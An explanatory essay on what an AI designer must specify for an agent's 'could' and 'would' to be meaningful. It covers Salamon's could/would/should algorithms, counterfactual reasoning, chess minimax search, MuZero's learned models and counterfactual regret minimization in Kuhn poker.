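# What an AI designer must specify for "could" and "would" to guide an agent's choices

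## What "could" and "would" mean inside a machine

Many computer programs choose what to do by comparing options. A chess program lists the legal moves, estimates where each leads, and plays the one with the best score. Scheduling software does much the same with timetables. People often describe their own choices this way too, as when someone says they could take the bus but it would be late. Decision theory, the study of how an agent ought to choose, usually starts from a table that lists the options and their results. How a machine should fill in that table, and why having one improves its choices, are separate questions.

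In 2009 Anna Salamon, an AI safety researcher, turned "could" and "would" into a design problem. Suppose you are building an artificial intelligence named Bob, and you want him to win you as many "utilons" (units of whatever you value) as he can. Should Bob have a model of the world in which there are many actions he "could" take, each of which "would" lead to a particular result? Many things change the world without such a model. A river reaches the sea, a thermostat keeps a room at twenty degrees, and evolution produced the eye, all without listing options. One can at least imagine a far more capable machine that does useful things in the same way.

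Salamon calls the option-listing design a could/would/should algorithm, or CSA. To specify one, you list alternatives a₁, a₂, …, aₙ, which the algorithm labels as actions it "could" take. For each alternative you supply a number U(aᵢ), its predicted payoff, which the algorithm labels as what "would" follow from taking it. The algorithm must then find the largest of these numbers and trigger the corresponding action, which is the one it "should" take.

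This definition doesn't require that the machine be physically capable of a₂, or that U(a₂) have anything to do with a₂. You can build a CSA around any made-up list of actions and any made-up payoffs. Some bare labelling is unavoidable, though. As Yudkowsky (2008) pointed out in *Possibility and Could-ness*, a planning program that did not treat its basic actions as reachable would have nothing to search through.

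### Four pieces of a puzzle

Salamon cared about this because CSAs are common. Humans approximate them, as do some other animals and many of the programs that humans write, which suggests that CSAs are useful. The evidence is a little weaker than it looks, because the animals may have inherited the habit from one ancestor, and programmers may have copied it from their own idea of how they think. The many examples could therefore amount to only one independent case, though even that would need explaining.

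Soares and Fallenstein, in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, consider a deterministic decision procedure running inside a deterministic environment, such as an algorithm in a virtual world. The procedure is going to select exactly one action. It passes through a single sequence of states, some of which we describe as "examining alternatives" and one of which we describe as "acting". People who find the usefulness of CSAs unsurprising probably imagine that the agent has several real options and gets the best one by thinking hard. That can't be the explanation here, because the program doesn't have several real options. We still need to explain why a machine that examines alternatives should do better than one wired differently.

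The payoffs in a useful CSA also can't be arbitrary labels. When a chess player thinks that she would lose a bishop by taking the pawn, that "would" has some property that makes it worth having and that a random number lacks. Salamon did not claim to know what the property was, or how to build an algorithm whose "woulds" have it.

The last piece the designer must specify is the strangest, because if the machine is going to take a₁, then U(a₂) is the answer to a question about something that cannot happen. It isn't clear what such a question means, let alone what would make one answer better than another.

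### A robot with two numbers

A simple robot shows how little the definition guarantees. The robot sits at a T-junction, with a charger down one of the two arms. The programmer types in U(left) = 1 and U(right) = 0. The robot compares the numbers and turns left because 1 is larger.

This robot meets every clause of the definition, yet it would behave identically in every corridor if we replaced its list, numbers and comparison with the single instruction "turn left". If the charger is on the left, the robot does well only because the programmer knew where the charger was, or by luck. If the charger is on the right, the robot's battery runs flat even though its memory holds a predicted payoff of 1.

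There is more than one thing that can go wrong with a robot like this, and different tests bring the different faults to light.

**The numbers do not cause the action.** Suppose the two numbers scroll across a screen on the robot's back, but the wires from them go nowhere, and a separate circuit makes the wheels follow the left-hand wall. Strictly speaking this is no longer a CSA, because the comparison does not trigger anything. An onlooker could easily take it for one. The test is to reach in and swap the numbers, so that right gets the 1, and see whether the wheels respond. (A person who makes up her mind and draws up the list of pros and cons afterwards has the same fault.)

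Some early readers of Salamon's proposal objected that the definition covers everything. Physicists can describe a planet's path, roughly speaking, as the one out of all conceivable paths that minimises a certain quantity. In that description, the planet "could" take any path, each path has a score, and the planet follows the one with the lowest score. A pebble obeys the same laws, which cover what would happen to it in any circumstances, so it seems to qualify as well. If planets and pebbles are CSAs, telling a designer to build a CSA, or not to, gives her no guidance.

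The swapping test answers most of this objection. The hand-labelled robot has a memory cell that holds the score for turning right. If you raise that score to 2 and change nothing else, the robot turns right. Nobody can find a corresponding cell in a planet. The rejected orbits and their scores exist on the physicist's page, and the planet would move the same way if no one had written them down. One reply to the objection was that you might as well suppose the planet wants to be a whale and can't manage it. The physicist's choice of score is also arbitrary, because many different quantities are smallest along the same orbit, and nothing singles out one of them as the planet's payoff.

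The objection is still partly right. Nobody has a precise rule for deciding which patterns in a brain or a large trained network count as a list of alternatives. One of the critics held that an agent is just one kind of jumble of wires, a compressed version of an enormous look-up table, and that he knew of no way to make the distinction sharp. That seems right, but it is less of a problem for a designer, who knows where she put the numbers, than for someone studying a finished brain.

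**The numbers cause the action but do not track outcomes.** The hand-labelled robot as first described has this fault, the one Salamon worried about most. Experience usually doesn't expose it quickly, because the robot only ever tries the action it chooses.

Suppose turning left yields 1 and turning right would yield 5, but the robot has U(left) = 1 and U(right) = 0. It turns left and receives 1, as predicted. After a thousand runs, the log contains a thousand correct predictions, yet the robot has received 4 less than it could have on every run, a shortfall decision theorists call *regret*. The false value is U(right), and the log contains no evidence about it because the robot never turns right.

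An action whose score is too low can go untried forever, whereas a score that is too high leads the robot to try the action and exposes the error. If the programmer had typed U(right) = 9, the robot would have turned right on the first morning, received 5, and revealed an error of 4. Letting the robot revise its scores from what it receives helps little, because it revises only the score of the action it takes, so U(left) correctly stays at 1 and U(right) stays at 0. A change in the world can occasionally lead the robot to try the right arm, for instance if the left arm starts yielding −1. Otherwise someone has to make the robot turn right despite its scores, or get evidence about the right arm from another source.

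**The payoffs are accurate, but comparing them has no advantage over a fixed rule.** If the robot has a good camera and an accurate map, it can measure the distance to the charger down each arm and calculate both payoffs correctly. But the charger in this building is always on the left, so the robot chooses left every time. A robot with the single instruction to go left reaches the charger sooner and uses less battery.

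So accurate "woulds" are not enough to justify a CSA. Salamon's sketch of when one is justified assumes, roughly, that Bob affects the world only through his policy, the rule that gives his action for every input he might receive. His internal wiring has no effects of its own. Under that assumption, if you, the builder, can work out which policy is best, you may as well build that calculation into Bob and let him do it on the spot, because the effects on the world are the same. But you gain nothing by this, since you could have done the calculation beforehand and installed the resulting policy as a table.

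Calculation takes time and resources, which favors working out a choice when it arises over installing a table of choices in advance. A chess table would need a reply to every possible position, which is infeasible, while a program in the middle of a game can use all its computation on the current position. Someone might instead write a compact set of rules that picks a good move directly from the board, but some earlier process had to discover those rules, and it may well have done plenty of trying and comparing of its own. The assumption about wiring can fail too. If the heat from Bob's processors affected the world as much as his decisions did, you might be better off with different wiring that computed less, or computed elsewhere.

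### Runways without aeroplanes

Salamon uses "cargo cult could/woulds" to mean alternatives and payoffs that look like useful ones but lack whatever made those useful. The image comes from the physicist Richard Feynman's *Cargo Cult Science* (1974), a commencement address at the California Institute of Technology. Feynman described people in the South Seas who had seen aeroplanes land with good materials during the war and wanted it to happen again. They made runways with fires along the sides and built a hut for a man to sit in, with two pieces of wood on his head for headphones and bamboo sticks for antennas. Feynman said "the form is perfect", but no aeroplanes landed.

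The hand-labelled robot is a runway of this sort. Its programmer knew that clever agents have options and payoffs, so gave the robot both. To guard against this, Salamon wanted designers to *reduce* the concepts they rely on. A reduction of "would" explains it as a computation that you could build without already having the concept. By her standard, to reduce a concept you should know both how to make a circuit that computes it and exactly what good results an agent would miss without that circuit. Until you know both, you have to keep analysing.

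Salamon expected readers to find this fussy, and compared them to beginners in mathematics who want to add fractions by adding the tops and adding the bottoms. With a half and a third, this gives two fifths, which is less than a half. Beginners who are told they can't do this demand to know why not, as if the procedure were sound until someone refuted it, while more experienced students expect it to be justified first. Salamon thought that "consider your options and pick the best" needed the same kind of justification. It may work in humans because of features of human minds that nobody has noticed, in which case a machine built to the same outline would lose their benefit.

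To find out which features of a machine that compares actions matter, one can disable one part, such as the payoff calculation, run the machine again, and see whether anything gets worse. This is called an ablation. The same speech by Feynman describes a similar approach in an experiment that he credited to a man named Young in 1937. Young had a long corridor with doors along both sides, and he wanted rats to learn to go to the third door along from wherever he let them in. The rats kept going to the door where the food had been last time. To find out how they recognized it, Young painted the doors to match, used chemicals to change the smell after every run, and then covered the corridor so that the rats could not steer by the laboratory lights. They could still tell. He finally discovered that they recognized the place by the sound of the floor under their feet, and he stopped that by setting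 the corridor in sand. According to Feynman, later researchers who ran rat experiments ignored all of this.

### Which facts to keep

We can return to the impossible question with a slightly better program, which makes the robot turn left unless its sensor detects smoke on the left. Today there is no smoke, so the robot will turn left. We want to know U(right), the payoff if it turned right.

If we add "the robot turns right" to everything we know, we get a contradiction, because the program and the sensor reading already imply that it turns left. In classical logic, anything follows from a contradiction, so we could prove both that turning right would yield a million and that it would yield nothing. To get a usable answer, we have to give up some of the facts and keep others.

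The philosopher Nelson Goodman illustrated this difficulty in 1947 with the example of a match. When we see a dry, well-made match lying on a table, we say that it would have lit if someone had struck it. We are relying on several facts, such as that the match was dry and that there was enough oxygen. But it is also a fact that the match did not light. If we keep that fact, along with the oxygen and the good workmanship, and add the striking, we can conclude that if someone had struck the match, it would not have been dry. This is clearly the wrong way to reason, but it is much harder to state a rule that forbids it. The obvious rule, to keep whatever *would* still have been true if someone had struck the match, is not a reduction by Salamon's standard because it uses the very idea we were trying to explain.

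There are two obvious ways to imagine the robot turning right. We can keep the building smoke-free and suppose that the wheels turn right regardless of the program. Then the robot rolls down a clear corridor into an empty room and gets nothing. Or we can keep the program as it is and suppose whatever would have made it turn right. Then there is smoke on the left, probably from a fire, and turning right saves the robot from burning. The two methods give very different values of U(right) for the same program in the same building. The second value is useless for deciding what to do, since turning right doesn't start a fire on the left.

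Ordinary speech allows two readings of "would." McNamara, in *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism*, borrows a case from the philosopher Frank Jackson in which a man called Fred teeters on the edge of a roof and then steps down. One onlooker says that if Fred had jumped, he would have died. Another says that Fred isn't suicidal and would have jumped only with a net below him, so he would have lived. Neither claim seems false, but they can't both be true. Philosophers call the second kind of claim *backtracking*, because it assumes a different past to explain the jump. Most causal decision theorists follow David Lewis in setting backtracking aside when they want to find out what an action causes. A designer can do the same if she has a rule for treating the action as independent of its usual causes, and causal models supply one.

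Even so, treating the action as independent of its causes creates a problem. If the laws of nature are deterministic, McNamara observes, then on the standard theory any difference in what you do now means either that the laws were broken or that the distant past was different. Lewis accepted a break in the laws, a small local miracle just before the act. Cian Dorr prefers to keep the laws and let the past differ in microscopic detail. For choices about chargers and corridors, it makes no difference which of them is right. But philosophers have constructed cases where it matters a good deal that acting differently would require either a broken law or a different past.

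Sandgren and Williamson (2020), in *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, give one of the cleanest. Simone is convinced that the laws are deterministic. Someone offers her a bet on H, a proposition about the past that she is 99 percent sure of. If she bets and H is true, she wins a car worth $10,000; if she bets and H is false, she loses $10. Simone also happens to know that H, together with the laws, determines that she will not bet. If she reasons in the usual way, she notes that she cannot affect H, and computes

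0.99 × $10,000 − 0.01 × $10 = $9,899.90,

which beats the nothing she gets by refusing. But if she does bet, H is false, and she loses her $10. There is no lawful way for her to win the car.

Sandgren and Williamson allow that Simone's statement "If I were to bet, I would win a car" may well be true. They consider it irrelevant to her choice because she is certain that it could come true only through a violation of the actual laws. They propose that, for each act, she rule out the states in which performing it would break a law, rescale the remaining probabilities so that they add up to one, and then average the payoffs. For betting, the only state left is the one where H is false, and the payoff is −$10. Refusing gives 0, so she refuses. McNamara gets sensible answers in similar cases in another way, by attending to how the meaning of "would" shifts with context. A committed causal decision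 theorist could instead insist that Simone ought to bet, though that is hard to believe.

The case is contrived, and it depends on Simone's knowing *which* past state rules out *which* act. Someone who believes in determinism but doesn't know which of her options the past excludes should still take all of them seriously, as Sandgren and Williamson themselves say. But the case shows that a payoff can be correct about what would happen if the agent took an act and still lead her to choose wrongly.

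Programs may also be closer to Simone's position than people are, because a program can hold a copy of its own code. Logic determines the code's output on a given input, as it does the sum of two numbers, so a different output is logically impossible and no small miracle would produce it. Soares and Fallenstein call conditionals about such impossibilities *counterpossibles*, and when they wrote, they knew of no formal method for evaluating them that was suitable for decision theory.

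### An agent that has not decided yet

Many people reply that the problem is an illusion. While the agent is still comparing actions, they argue, it doesn't know which one it will take. None of the actions on its list contradicts anything it knows, so it never has to reason about the impossible. The actions it doesn't take become counterfactual only after the calculation is over.

The word "counterfactual" suggests a known falsehood, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against reading it that way. One can say that if there had been intensive agriculture in the Americas before Columbus, certain marks would appear on the landscape, and then point to the marks as evidence that there was. Likewise, an undecided agent can use "if I turned right" without assuming that it won't. It may also attach probabilities to its own options as it deliberates, although philosophers disagree about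 this. Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi held that one cannot rationally have a probability for an act while deciding whether to do it. *Deliberation welcomes prediction* (Hájek 2016) goes through the main arguments for that thesis and rejects them.

But an agent that doesn't know what it will do still needs a way to compute U(right). The robot with the smoke sensor may have no idea which way it will turn, but it still has to decide whether to evaluate the right turn in a building with a fire or in one without, so Goodman's problem of which facts to keep remains unsolved.

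An agent may also know its choice in advance. The informal essay *Initial Thoughts on Dissolving “Couldness”*, which its author published without endorsing, argues that an algorithm cannot in general do this. If it had a subroutine that predicted its choice, it could call the subroutine and then do something else, making the prediction wrong. This shows that no such subroutine works for every algorithm. But many algorithms are still easy to predict, including those that call the subroutine and do what it predicted, and our first robot, whose choice anybody can read off from two numbers. An agent also could not save effort by predicting its action and then taking it. Any prediction would come true, whether the action was good or bad, so the prediction would contain no information about which action was better.

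So a designer who wants to give Bob a "could" and a "would" has to answer five questions, and one can put the same five to any existing system that appears to compare its options:

1. Which alternatives does the system list?
2. When it evaluates one of them, what does it change, and what does it keep fixed?
3. How does it compute the payoff from there?
4. How does the comparison drive the action?
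5. In which worlds does this pay, compared with a system that does without it?

The hand-labelled robot lists two options, left and right. It doesn't work out what would happen under each by changing some facts and holding others fixed, because a person typed in the payoffs. It does turn in the direction with the larger payoff, but it wouldn't do better in any building than a robot instructed to "turn left".

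## A game-playing program that searches ahead

Unlike the hand-labelled robot, whose payoffs a person had typed in, a chess program works out its own payoffs. It starts from the current position and the rules of chess, and marks every legal move as one it could play. It then makes one of those moves on an internal copy of the board, marks the resulting position as reachable, and goes on to the moves available from there.

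Planning programs with no opponent often work in the same way, which programmers call *forward chaining* and Yudkowsky describes in *Possibility and Could-ness*. The program keeps a collection of states labelled "reachable from START". Whenever an action leads from a state in the collection to a new one, the program adds the new state. Once the collection contains the goal, the program has a plan. The label passes along a chain of steps, just as a driver who knows the road from San Jose to San Francisco, and the road from there to Berkeley, can get from San Jose to Berkeley. Every chain has to begin somewhere, so the program labels its basic actions as reachable by definition.

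Such a definition can fail in practice. A robot may list "raise the arm" as an option when the arm's motor has burnt out, and then every plan that begins with that action fails. A chess program is less likely to fail this way because naming a legal move is enough to make it.

### Could, if it wanted to

Yudkowsky proposes that "could" amounts to this label. If you say that you could reach some state, you mean that you have found a chain of actions that would lead there if you took them. He thinks that human brains run a planning procedure that uses such labels, and that people mistake the labels for features of the world.

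This makes "could" compatible with determinism. Suppose a chess program always takes an undefended queen, and in the current position it can either take one or push a pawn. The program lists the pawn move, works out what follows, and rejects it. Given its code, it was never going to push the pawn. But "the program could push the pawn" is still true, because it means that the pawn move is on the program's list. Yudkowsky's own example is a man near a cliff who isn't suicidal. He could jump off if he wanted to, but it is physically impossible that he will, because his brain will not produce the wish.

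People also use "could" to express a probability. "I could have a heart attack at any time" means there is always some chance of one, not that I can have one whenever I want. The two uses are easy to confuse when you think about your own choices, because you usually assign some probability to any action you are still considering. A program that confused them would rule out moves because it seldom played them, before evaluating whether they were good.

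There are better reasons for ruling out options. Yudkowsky imagines someone trying to cover a board of 24 squares with 12 dominoes. She can try one arrangement after another, or colour the squares alternately grey and yellow and notice that every domino covers one of each. If the board has unequal numbers of grey and yellow squares, no arrangement will work, and she can stop searching.

All of this concerns which alternatives go on the list. The program still has to work out what would follow from each of them.

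### Two moves and two replies

*Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (Shannon, 1950) described the standard method, *minimax*. Suppose White must choose between two moves, A and B, and Black has two possible replies to each. The program scores each of the four resulting positions, with positive numbers being good for White.

| White's move | Score after Black's first reply | Score after Black's second reply | Lower of the two |
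|---|---|---|---|
| A | +9 | −5 | −5 |
| B | +1 | +2 | +1 |

The program assumes that Black will choose the reply that is worse for White, so U(A) = −5 and U(B) = +1, and the program plays B. If it had averaged over the replies, it would have scored A at +2 and B at +1.5 and played A, a move that relies on Black overlooking the better reply. To look further ahead, the program adds more layers to the tree and works back from the end, taking the lowest score wherever Black moves and the highest wherever White does.

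The program varies its own move and keeps the rest of the position fixed. Goodman's problem of which facts to keep doesn't arise, because the rules of chess give the next position for any legal move, whatever the player's reasons for choosing it. When the program evaluates A, it doesn't use any facts about its own code, including the fact that the code will reject A. Nobody has to make a decision like the one needed for the smoke-sensing robot, where someone had to decide whether turning right meant that there was a fire.

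But these "woulds" assume that the opponent will choose the reply that is worst for the program. The −5 is the worst that A can lead to, and against a weak player, A might well lead to +9. The "woulds" also depend on the four scores at the end of the tree. A score is certain only if the game has finished, and a program can rarely search that far. Shannon suggested estimating the score by counting 9 for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn, with small adjustments for things like weak pawns and freedom of movement.

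If the program stops to count in the middle of an exchange, its estimate can be badly wrong. Suppose White's queen takes a pawn that another pawn defends. White is now a pawn ahead, so a program that looks only one move ahead scores the capture at +1. Black then takes the queen, which leaves White 8 points behind. Shannon wanted programs to use the estimate only in quiet positions, and to follow captures through until they reached one. A program without this precaution fits Salamon's phrase "cargo cult" because it has legal alternatives and calculates a payoff for each, but still loses its queen for a pawn.

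### Why put a search inside the machine?

Salamon's argument about Bob gives part of the answer. In an outline of the argument, she calls the machine Joe and names the premise the *policy-equivalence assumption*: the machine's policy affects the world, but the details of its wiring don't. You can therefore put your own method of choosing inside Joe without losing anything.

Joe's "would" comes from you, the builder. The number Joe attaches to a policy is your estimate of what would happen if you built a machine that followed that policy. You need a "would" of your own to make the estimate, and we can ask where you got it. Salamon accepts that this is a regress but doesn't think it is vicious, because we can still study which kinds of builder would create which kinds of machine. That seems right, though any mistakes in your estimates will also be in Joe's. Chess is an easy case because the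 builder knows the rules.

Chess also fits the policy-equivalence assumption closely, since the result of a game depends only on the moves. But searching is better than using a ready-made table only when computation is limited, and how much work it saves then depends on the size of the game.

In noughts and crosses, each of the nine squares is blank or holds a nought or a cross, so there are at most 3⁹ = 19,683 ways to fill the board. Many of these can't occur in a game. Any computer can store a table of that size, and a search would play no better. Shannon considered a similar "dictionary" for chess and put the number of entries at roughly 10⁴³. (His formula counts arrangements with all 32 pieces on the board, so the figure is only a rough one.)

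Searching to the end of the game is just as hopeless. Shannon estimated that a typical position has about 30 legal moves, which gives about a thousand combinations of a move and a reply, and that a game lasts about 40 moves by each side. That makes 10¹²⁰ possible lines of play. A machine that examined a million lines a second would need more than 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move.

A short search from the actual position is feasible. Looking two moves ahead for each side means examining about a million lines, which would take this machine one second, or 40 seconds over a 40-move game. Filling in the dictionary with the same search would take 10⁴³ seconds and give exactly the same moves. Searching during play avoids nearly all of this work because the search runs only from positions that come up in the game.

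Sometimes a short rule works better than either deep search or a table. In the game of Nim, players take matches from piles. To apply the rule, a player writes the number of matches in each pile in binary, one above another, and counts the ones in each column. If every count is even, the player about to move is losing. With piles of 1, 2 and 3 matches, the numbers are 01, 10 and 11, and each column contains two ones, so the player to move should lose. A machine that uses this rule has to look only one move ahead, and Shannon reports that someone had built one. In 1914 Torres y Quevedo built a device that used an explicit set of rules and could always force checkmate with a king and rook against a king. Deep search is worth building into a machine when a table would be too large and nobody has found a rule like these.

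### When thinking takes time

The policy-equivalence assumption fails if the computation itself affects the result. Salamon's example is heat from the processors, but time is a much more common one. *Finding the Time to Think* (Muppidi, Darwish and colleagues, 2026) studies versions of Pac-Man, Tetris and Snake that keep running while the program searches. In Pac-Man, the ghosts keep moving, so a longer search finds a better move but may finish too late to use it.

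Muppidi and colleagues' program can search for one to four frames of the game, and runs 32 simulated continuations per frame. If it chooses four, it makes three quick moves while it searches, each taken straight from a trained network in about two milliseconds. On the fourth frame, it makes the move the search found. The search accounts for the three quick moves, so it plans for the situation in which its move will take effect. The researchers also tested two board games with a clock, Speed Hex and Speed Go, where the board stays the same while the player's time runs down.

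A program that has to decide how long to search can use up its time on that decision. Muppidi and colleagues avoided this by training a small network to pick the length of each search, which takes almost no time compared with the search itself. In all five games, this did better than using any single search length throughout. So in these games, the better design compares options in some positions but skips most of the comparison and reacts in others.

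The assumption also fails if someone in the world can read the program's code and respond to it, as happens in Newcomb's problem.

### When nobody supplies the rules

Shannon's program needs the rules of chess, and so does AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that taught itself chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself. Most real-world situations don't come with a set of rules. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that learns its own model of the game and uses it to search ahead.

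MuZero consists of three trained functions. The first turns what the program has observed, such as recent board positions, into a list of numbers called a hidden state. The second takes a hidden state and a possible action, and produces the next hidden state and a predicted reward. The third takes a hidden state and predicts its *value*, meaning the total future reward, and assigns a probability to each action the program could take there. These probabilities are called the *policy prior*.

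To choose an action, MuZero runs many simulations, each of which follows a path through imagined hidden states until it reaches one that it hasn't visited yet. At each step on the path, it takes the action with the highest value of

Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n),

where Q is the average payoff the search has found for the action so far, P is the action's probability under the policy prior, n is the number of times the search has tried the action from this state, N is the total number of tries for all actions there, and c is about 1.25. Suppose that after 16 simulations, the search has tried action A 15 times, with an average payoff of 0.60 and a prior of 0.7, and has tried action B once, with a payoff of 0.50 and a prior of 0.3. A scores 0.82 and B scores 1.25, so the search tries B next, even though B looks worse so far. If B's prior had been 0.01, its score would have been about 0.53, and the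 search would have gone on with A. At the end, MuZero favours the action that it tried most often.

MuZero trains the model by feeding it the moves from a stretch of a real game and comparing its predictions with what happened. It adjusts the model so that the predicted rewards match the real rewards, the predicted values match the later results, and the policy prior matches the search's choices. It does not check whether a hidden state corresponds to a real board.

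This changes the "coulds" as well as the "woulds". AlphaZero used the rules to find the legal moves at every point in its tree, but MuZero gets a list of them only for the real position. Deeper in the tree, nothing forbids an illegal move, and the search can continue past the end of the game. Illegal moves rarely cause trouble, because they never occur in the training games and the network soon learns to give them very low probability. But below the first move, "reachable" means only that the network rates a move as likely enough to try.

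Without being given the rules, MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly outperformed it at Go. It also set a record on a standard collection of 57 Atari games, beating the previous best program in 42 of them.

### Being right about payoffs only

*The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2020) explains why a model can be this loose and still be useful. A planner calculates a state's value by multiplying the next state's value by a discount γ, slightly below 1, and adding the next reward. This step is the *Bellman update*. Two models are *value equivalent* for a given set of policies and value functions if they produce the same Bellman updates for all of them.

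Suppose a door leads to a red room half the time and a blue room the other half, each room is worth 5, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. A model that always predicts the red room is wrong half the time, but it gives the door the correct value, 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, so a planner loses nothing by using it. If the goal changes so that the red room is worth 0 and the blue room 10, the door is still worth 4.5 on average, but the model gives it a value of 0.

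So a value-equivalent model is right about some questions and may be badly wrong about others. Grimm and colleagues prove that as one demands correct answers for more policies and more value functions, fewer models qualify, until only a perfect one is left. If the world has |S| states and |A| actions, and the model has to be right for m suitably independent policies and k suitably independent value functions, the remaining freedom in its predictions has a dimension of at most

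|S| · (|S| · |A| − m · k).

With ten states and two actions, requiring two policies and five value functions leaves at most 100 dimensions, and increasing the number of value functions to ten leaves none.

They also compared models trained for value equivalence with models trained in the usual way, to predict the next state as accurately as possible. The models were too small to capture everything about their environments, which included catching a falling object in a game and balancing a pole on a cart. Agents that planned with the value-equivalent models did better, especially when the models were very small.

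*Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues, 2025) shows that training like MuZero's can favor a wrong model over a correct one when the model makes random predictions. Suppose an action leads to a state worth 0 or a state worth 10, with equal chances. A correct model predicts each state half the time, so its prediction differs from the actual outcome by 10 half the time, and its average squared error is 50. A model that always predicts some third state worth 4 has errors of 4 and 6, and an average squared error of 26. Training would select this second model, though it puts the action's value at 4 when it should be 5.

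The correct model does worse because the method penalises variation in its predictions. Voelcker and colleagues correct this by estimating that variation and subtracting it. In the example, this reduces the correct model's error from 50 to 25, just below the other model's 26. The original MuZero avoided the problem because its model always makes the same prediction for the same state and action. Voelcker and colleagues prove that such a model can be enough to get the values right even in a random world, though in some of their experiments a corrected random model worked better.

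### Payoffs for actions the agent rarely takes

The robot at the T-junction never learned the value of turning right because it always turned left. MuZero has a milder version of the same problem. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) reports on 80 agents trained on three tasks: balancing a pole, landing a spacecraft and playing the Atari game Breakout. It compares the agents' predictions with the truth for every short sequence of actions, including ones the agents would hardly ever choose. The less likely an agent was to take a sequence, the worse its prediction tended to be. Predictions also got worse the further ahead they went, even for the agent's usual behaviour.

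They then removed the policy prior, so that the search treated all actions as equally promising, and replaced the value network with random play inside the model. The search failed completely in the landing task and in Breakout, but did much better when it had the prior. Shannon would have regarded such a prior as a way to save time. They conclude that it also keeps the search among the actions for which the model is accurate.

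Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, found something similar when they replaced MuZero's search with one that works through the actions in order. Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle game, has five actions, so five simulations are enough to try each one once. The agent then takes the action with the highest value. This is almost exactly Salamon's definition of a CSA, and it did much worse than following the policy prior with no search at all. It did badly even with a perfect simulator of the game, so errors in the model can't have been the only cause. The value network makes larger errors about the results of unusual actions, and an agent that always takes the action with the highest estimated value will often pick one whose value is too high. The T-junction robot soon corrected errors of this kind by trying the action and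 revising its score, but an agent that has finished training doesn't revise its estimates, so it keeps making the same mistake.

### What the search contributes

Hamrick and colleagues also asked what MuZero gains from searching. They tested it on eight tasks: two Atari games, a simplified Pac-Man, Sokoban, Go on a small board, and three tasks in which the agent controls a simulated body. MuZero can use its search for three purposes, which they switched off in different combinations. During training, the search can give the policy prior better targets to imitate. It can also choose the agent's moves, which changes the experience the agent learns from. After training, it can choose the moves in the test. In the table, 0% is the score of an untrained network and 100% is the score of the full program.

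| Full search supplies training targets | Search chooses moves in training | Search chooses moves in the test | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | 46.7% |
| yes | no | no | 68.5% |
| no | yes | no | 66.7% |
| yes | yes | no | 90.3% |
| yes | yes | yes | 100% |

Even the weakest version compares actions one step ahead when it computes its targets, so the experiment shows the value of deeper search but can't show how an agent that doesn't compare actions would perform.

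Most of the benefit came during training. An agent that had trained with search and then did without it still reached 90.3%. Searching in the test made a large difference only in Go and in Acrobot, a task about swinging up a jointed pendulum. Schrittwieser and colleagues had noticed the same contrast. MuZero's play in Go kept improving when they gave it up to a hundred times as long to search as it had in training, whereas in the Atari games the improvement stopped at around 100 simulations, and the trained network played well with hardly any search. It seems that the network learns to imitate the results of the search, and ends up as a compressed version of the table that nobody could write out. (Some trained networks may also carry out a search internally, without anyone having programmed one.)

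Looking only two steps ahead during training gave reasonable results, even in Sokoban and Go. Search also didn't help much in unfamiliar surroundings. Hamrick and colleagues trained agents on a few Pac-Man mazes and tested them on new ones. With the learned model, search helped very slightly up to 125 simulations, but performance fell sharply beyond that. With a perfect simulator, search helped more, but the agents still scored far below what they could have reached by training on the new mazes.

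More recent work agrees that search helps during training, and is more favourable to searching afterwards. *PriorZero* (2026) describes an agent for text adventure games that combines a language model's suggestions with a learned model and a MuZero-style search. Its designers switched off the search in tests on two games and concluded that it was "indispensable", though that word may be too strong for so few games. Like Hamrick's team, they say that search produces better targets for training, and they add that it keeps learning stable when rewards are rare. Muppidi and colleagues found that planners that had already finished training still played Pac-Man, Tetris and Speed Hex better with more simulations. This doesn't contradict the 2020 results, which came from different planners and games. The 2020 averages also don't show differences between positions, which the network that chooses how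 long to search exploits to do well.

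## A poker program that values moves it did not make

MuZero's predictions were least accurate for the actions it seldom took. In poker, a program can calculate exactly what a rejected action would have earned, even if it rarely takes that action. Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues (2007) built a method on this calculation, *counterfactual regret minimization* (CFR), in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information*. They proved that a player who uses CFR will do about as well, on average, as the best fixed strategy would have done against the same opponents.

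*An Introduction to Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Neller and Lanctot, 2013) demonstrates CFR on Kuhn poker, which is small enough to work through by hand. Two players each put one chip in the pot and draw one of three cards, numbered 1 to 3. Player 1 either passes or bets another chip, and then player 2 has the same choice. If player 1 passed and player 2 bet, player 1 gets one more turn. Passing after a bet means folding, which loses the chip already in the pot. If both players pass, the higher card wins 1 chip, and if both bet, it wins 2.

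Suppose you are player 2, you hold the 2, and player 1 bets. Player 1 has either the 1 or the 3, and you can't tell which. These two situations form an *information set*, a group of situations that look the same to the player who has to act. Kuhn poker has 12 information sets, six for each player. A strategy gives a probability for each action at each information set. You have to use the same probabilities in every situation in a set, since you can't tell them apart.

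Minimax search can work back from the end of a chess game because both players can see the board. In poker, the value of calling player 1's bet depends on how often player 1 bluffs, so it depends on what player 1 would do with a card they may not be holding.

### As if the player had tried to get there

The *counterfactual value* of an action a at an information set I is

v(I, a) = Σ π(h) · u(h, a),

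where the sum runs over the situations h in the set. The weight π(h) is the chance that the cards and the opponent's moves lead to h. The payoff u(h, a) is what the player would get on average by taking a in h and then going on with the current strategy.

Suppose player 1 always bets with the 3 and bets half the time with the 1. Each of the six possible deals has a chance of 1/6, so when you hold the 2 and face a bet, the case where player 1 has the 3 gets a weight of 1/6 and the case where player 1 has the 1 gets 1/12. Calling loses 2 chips to the 3 and wins 2 from the 1, so its value is −2/6 + 2/12 = −1/6. Folding loses 1 chip in either case, so its value is −1/4, and calling is the better choice.

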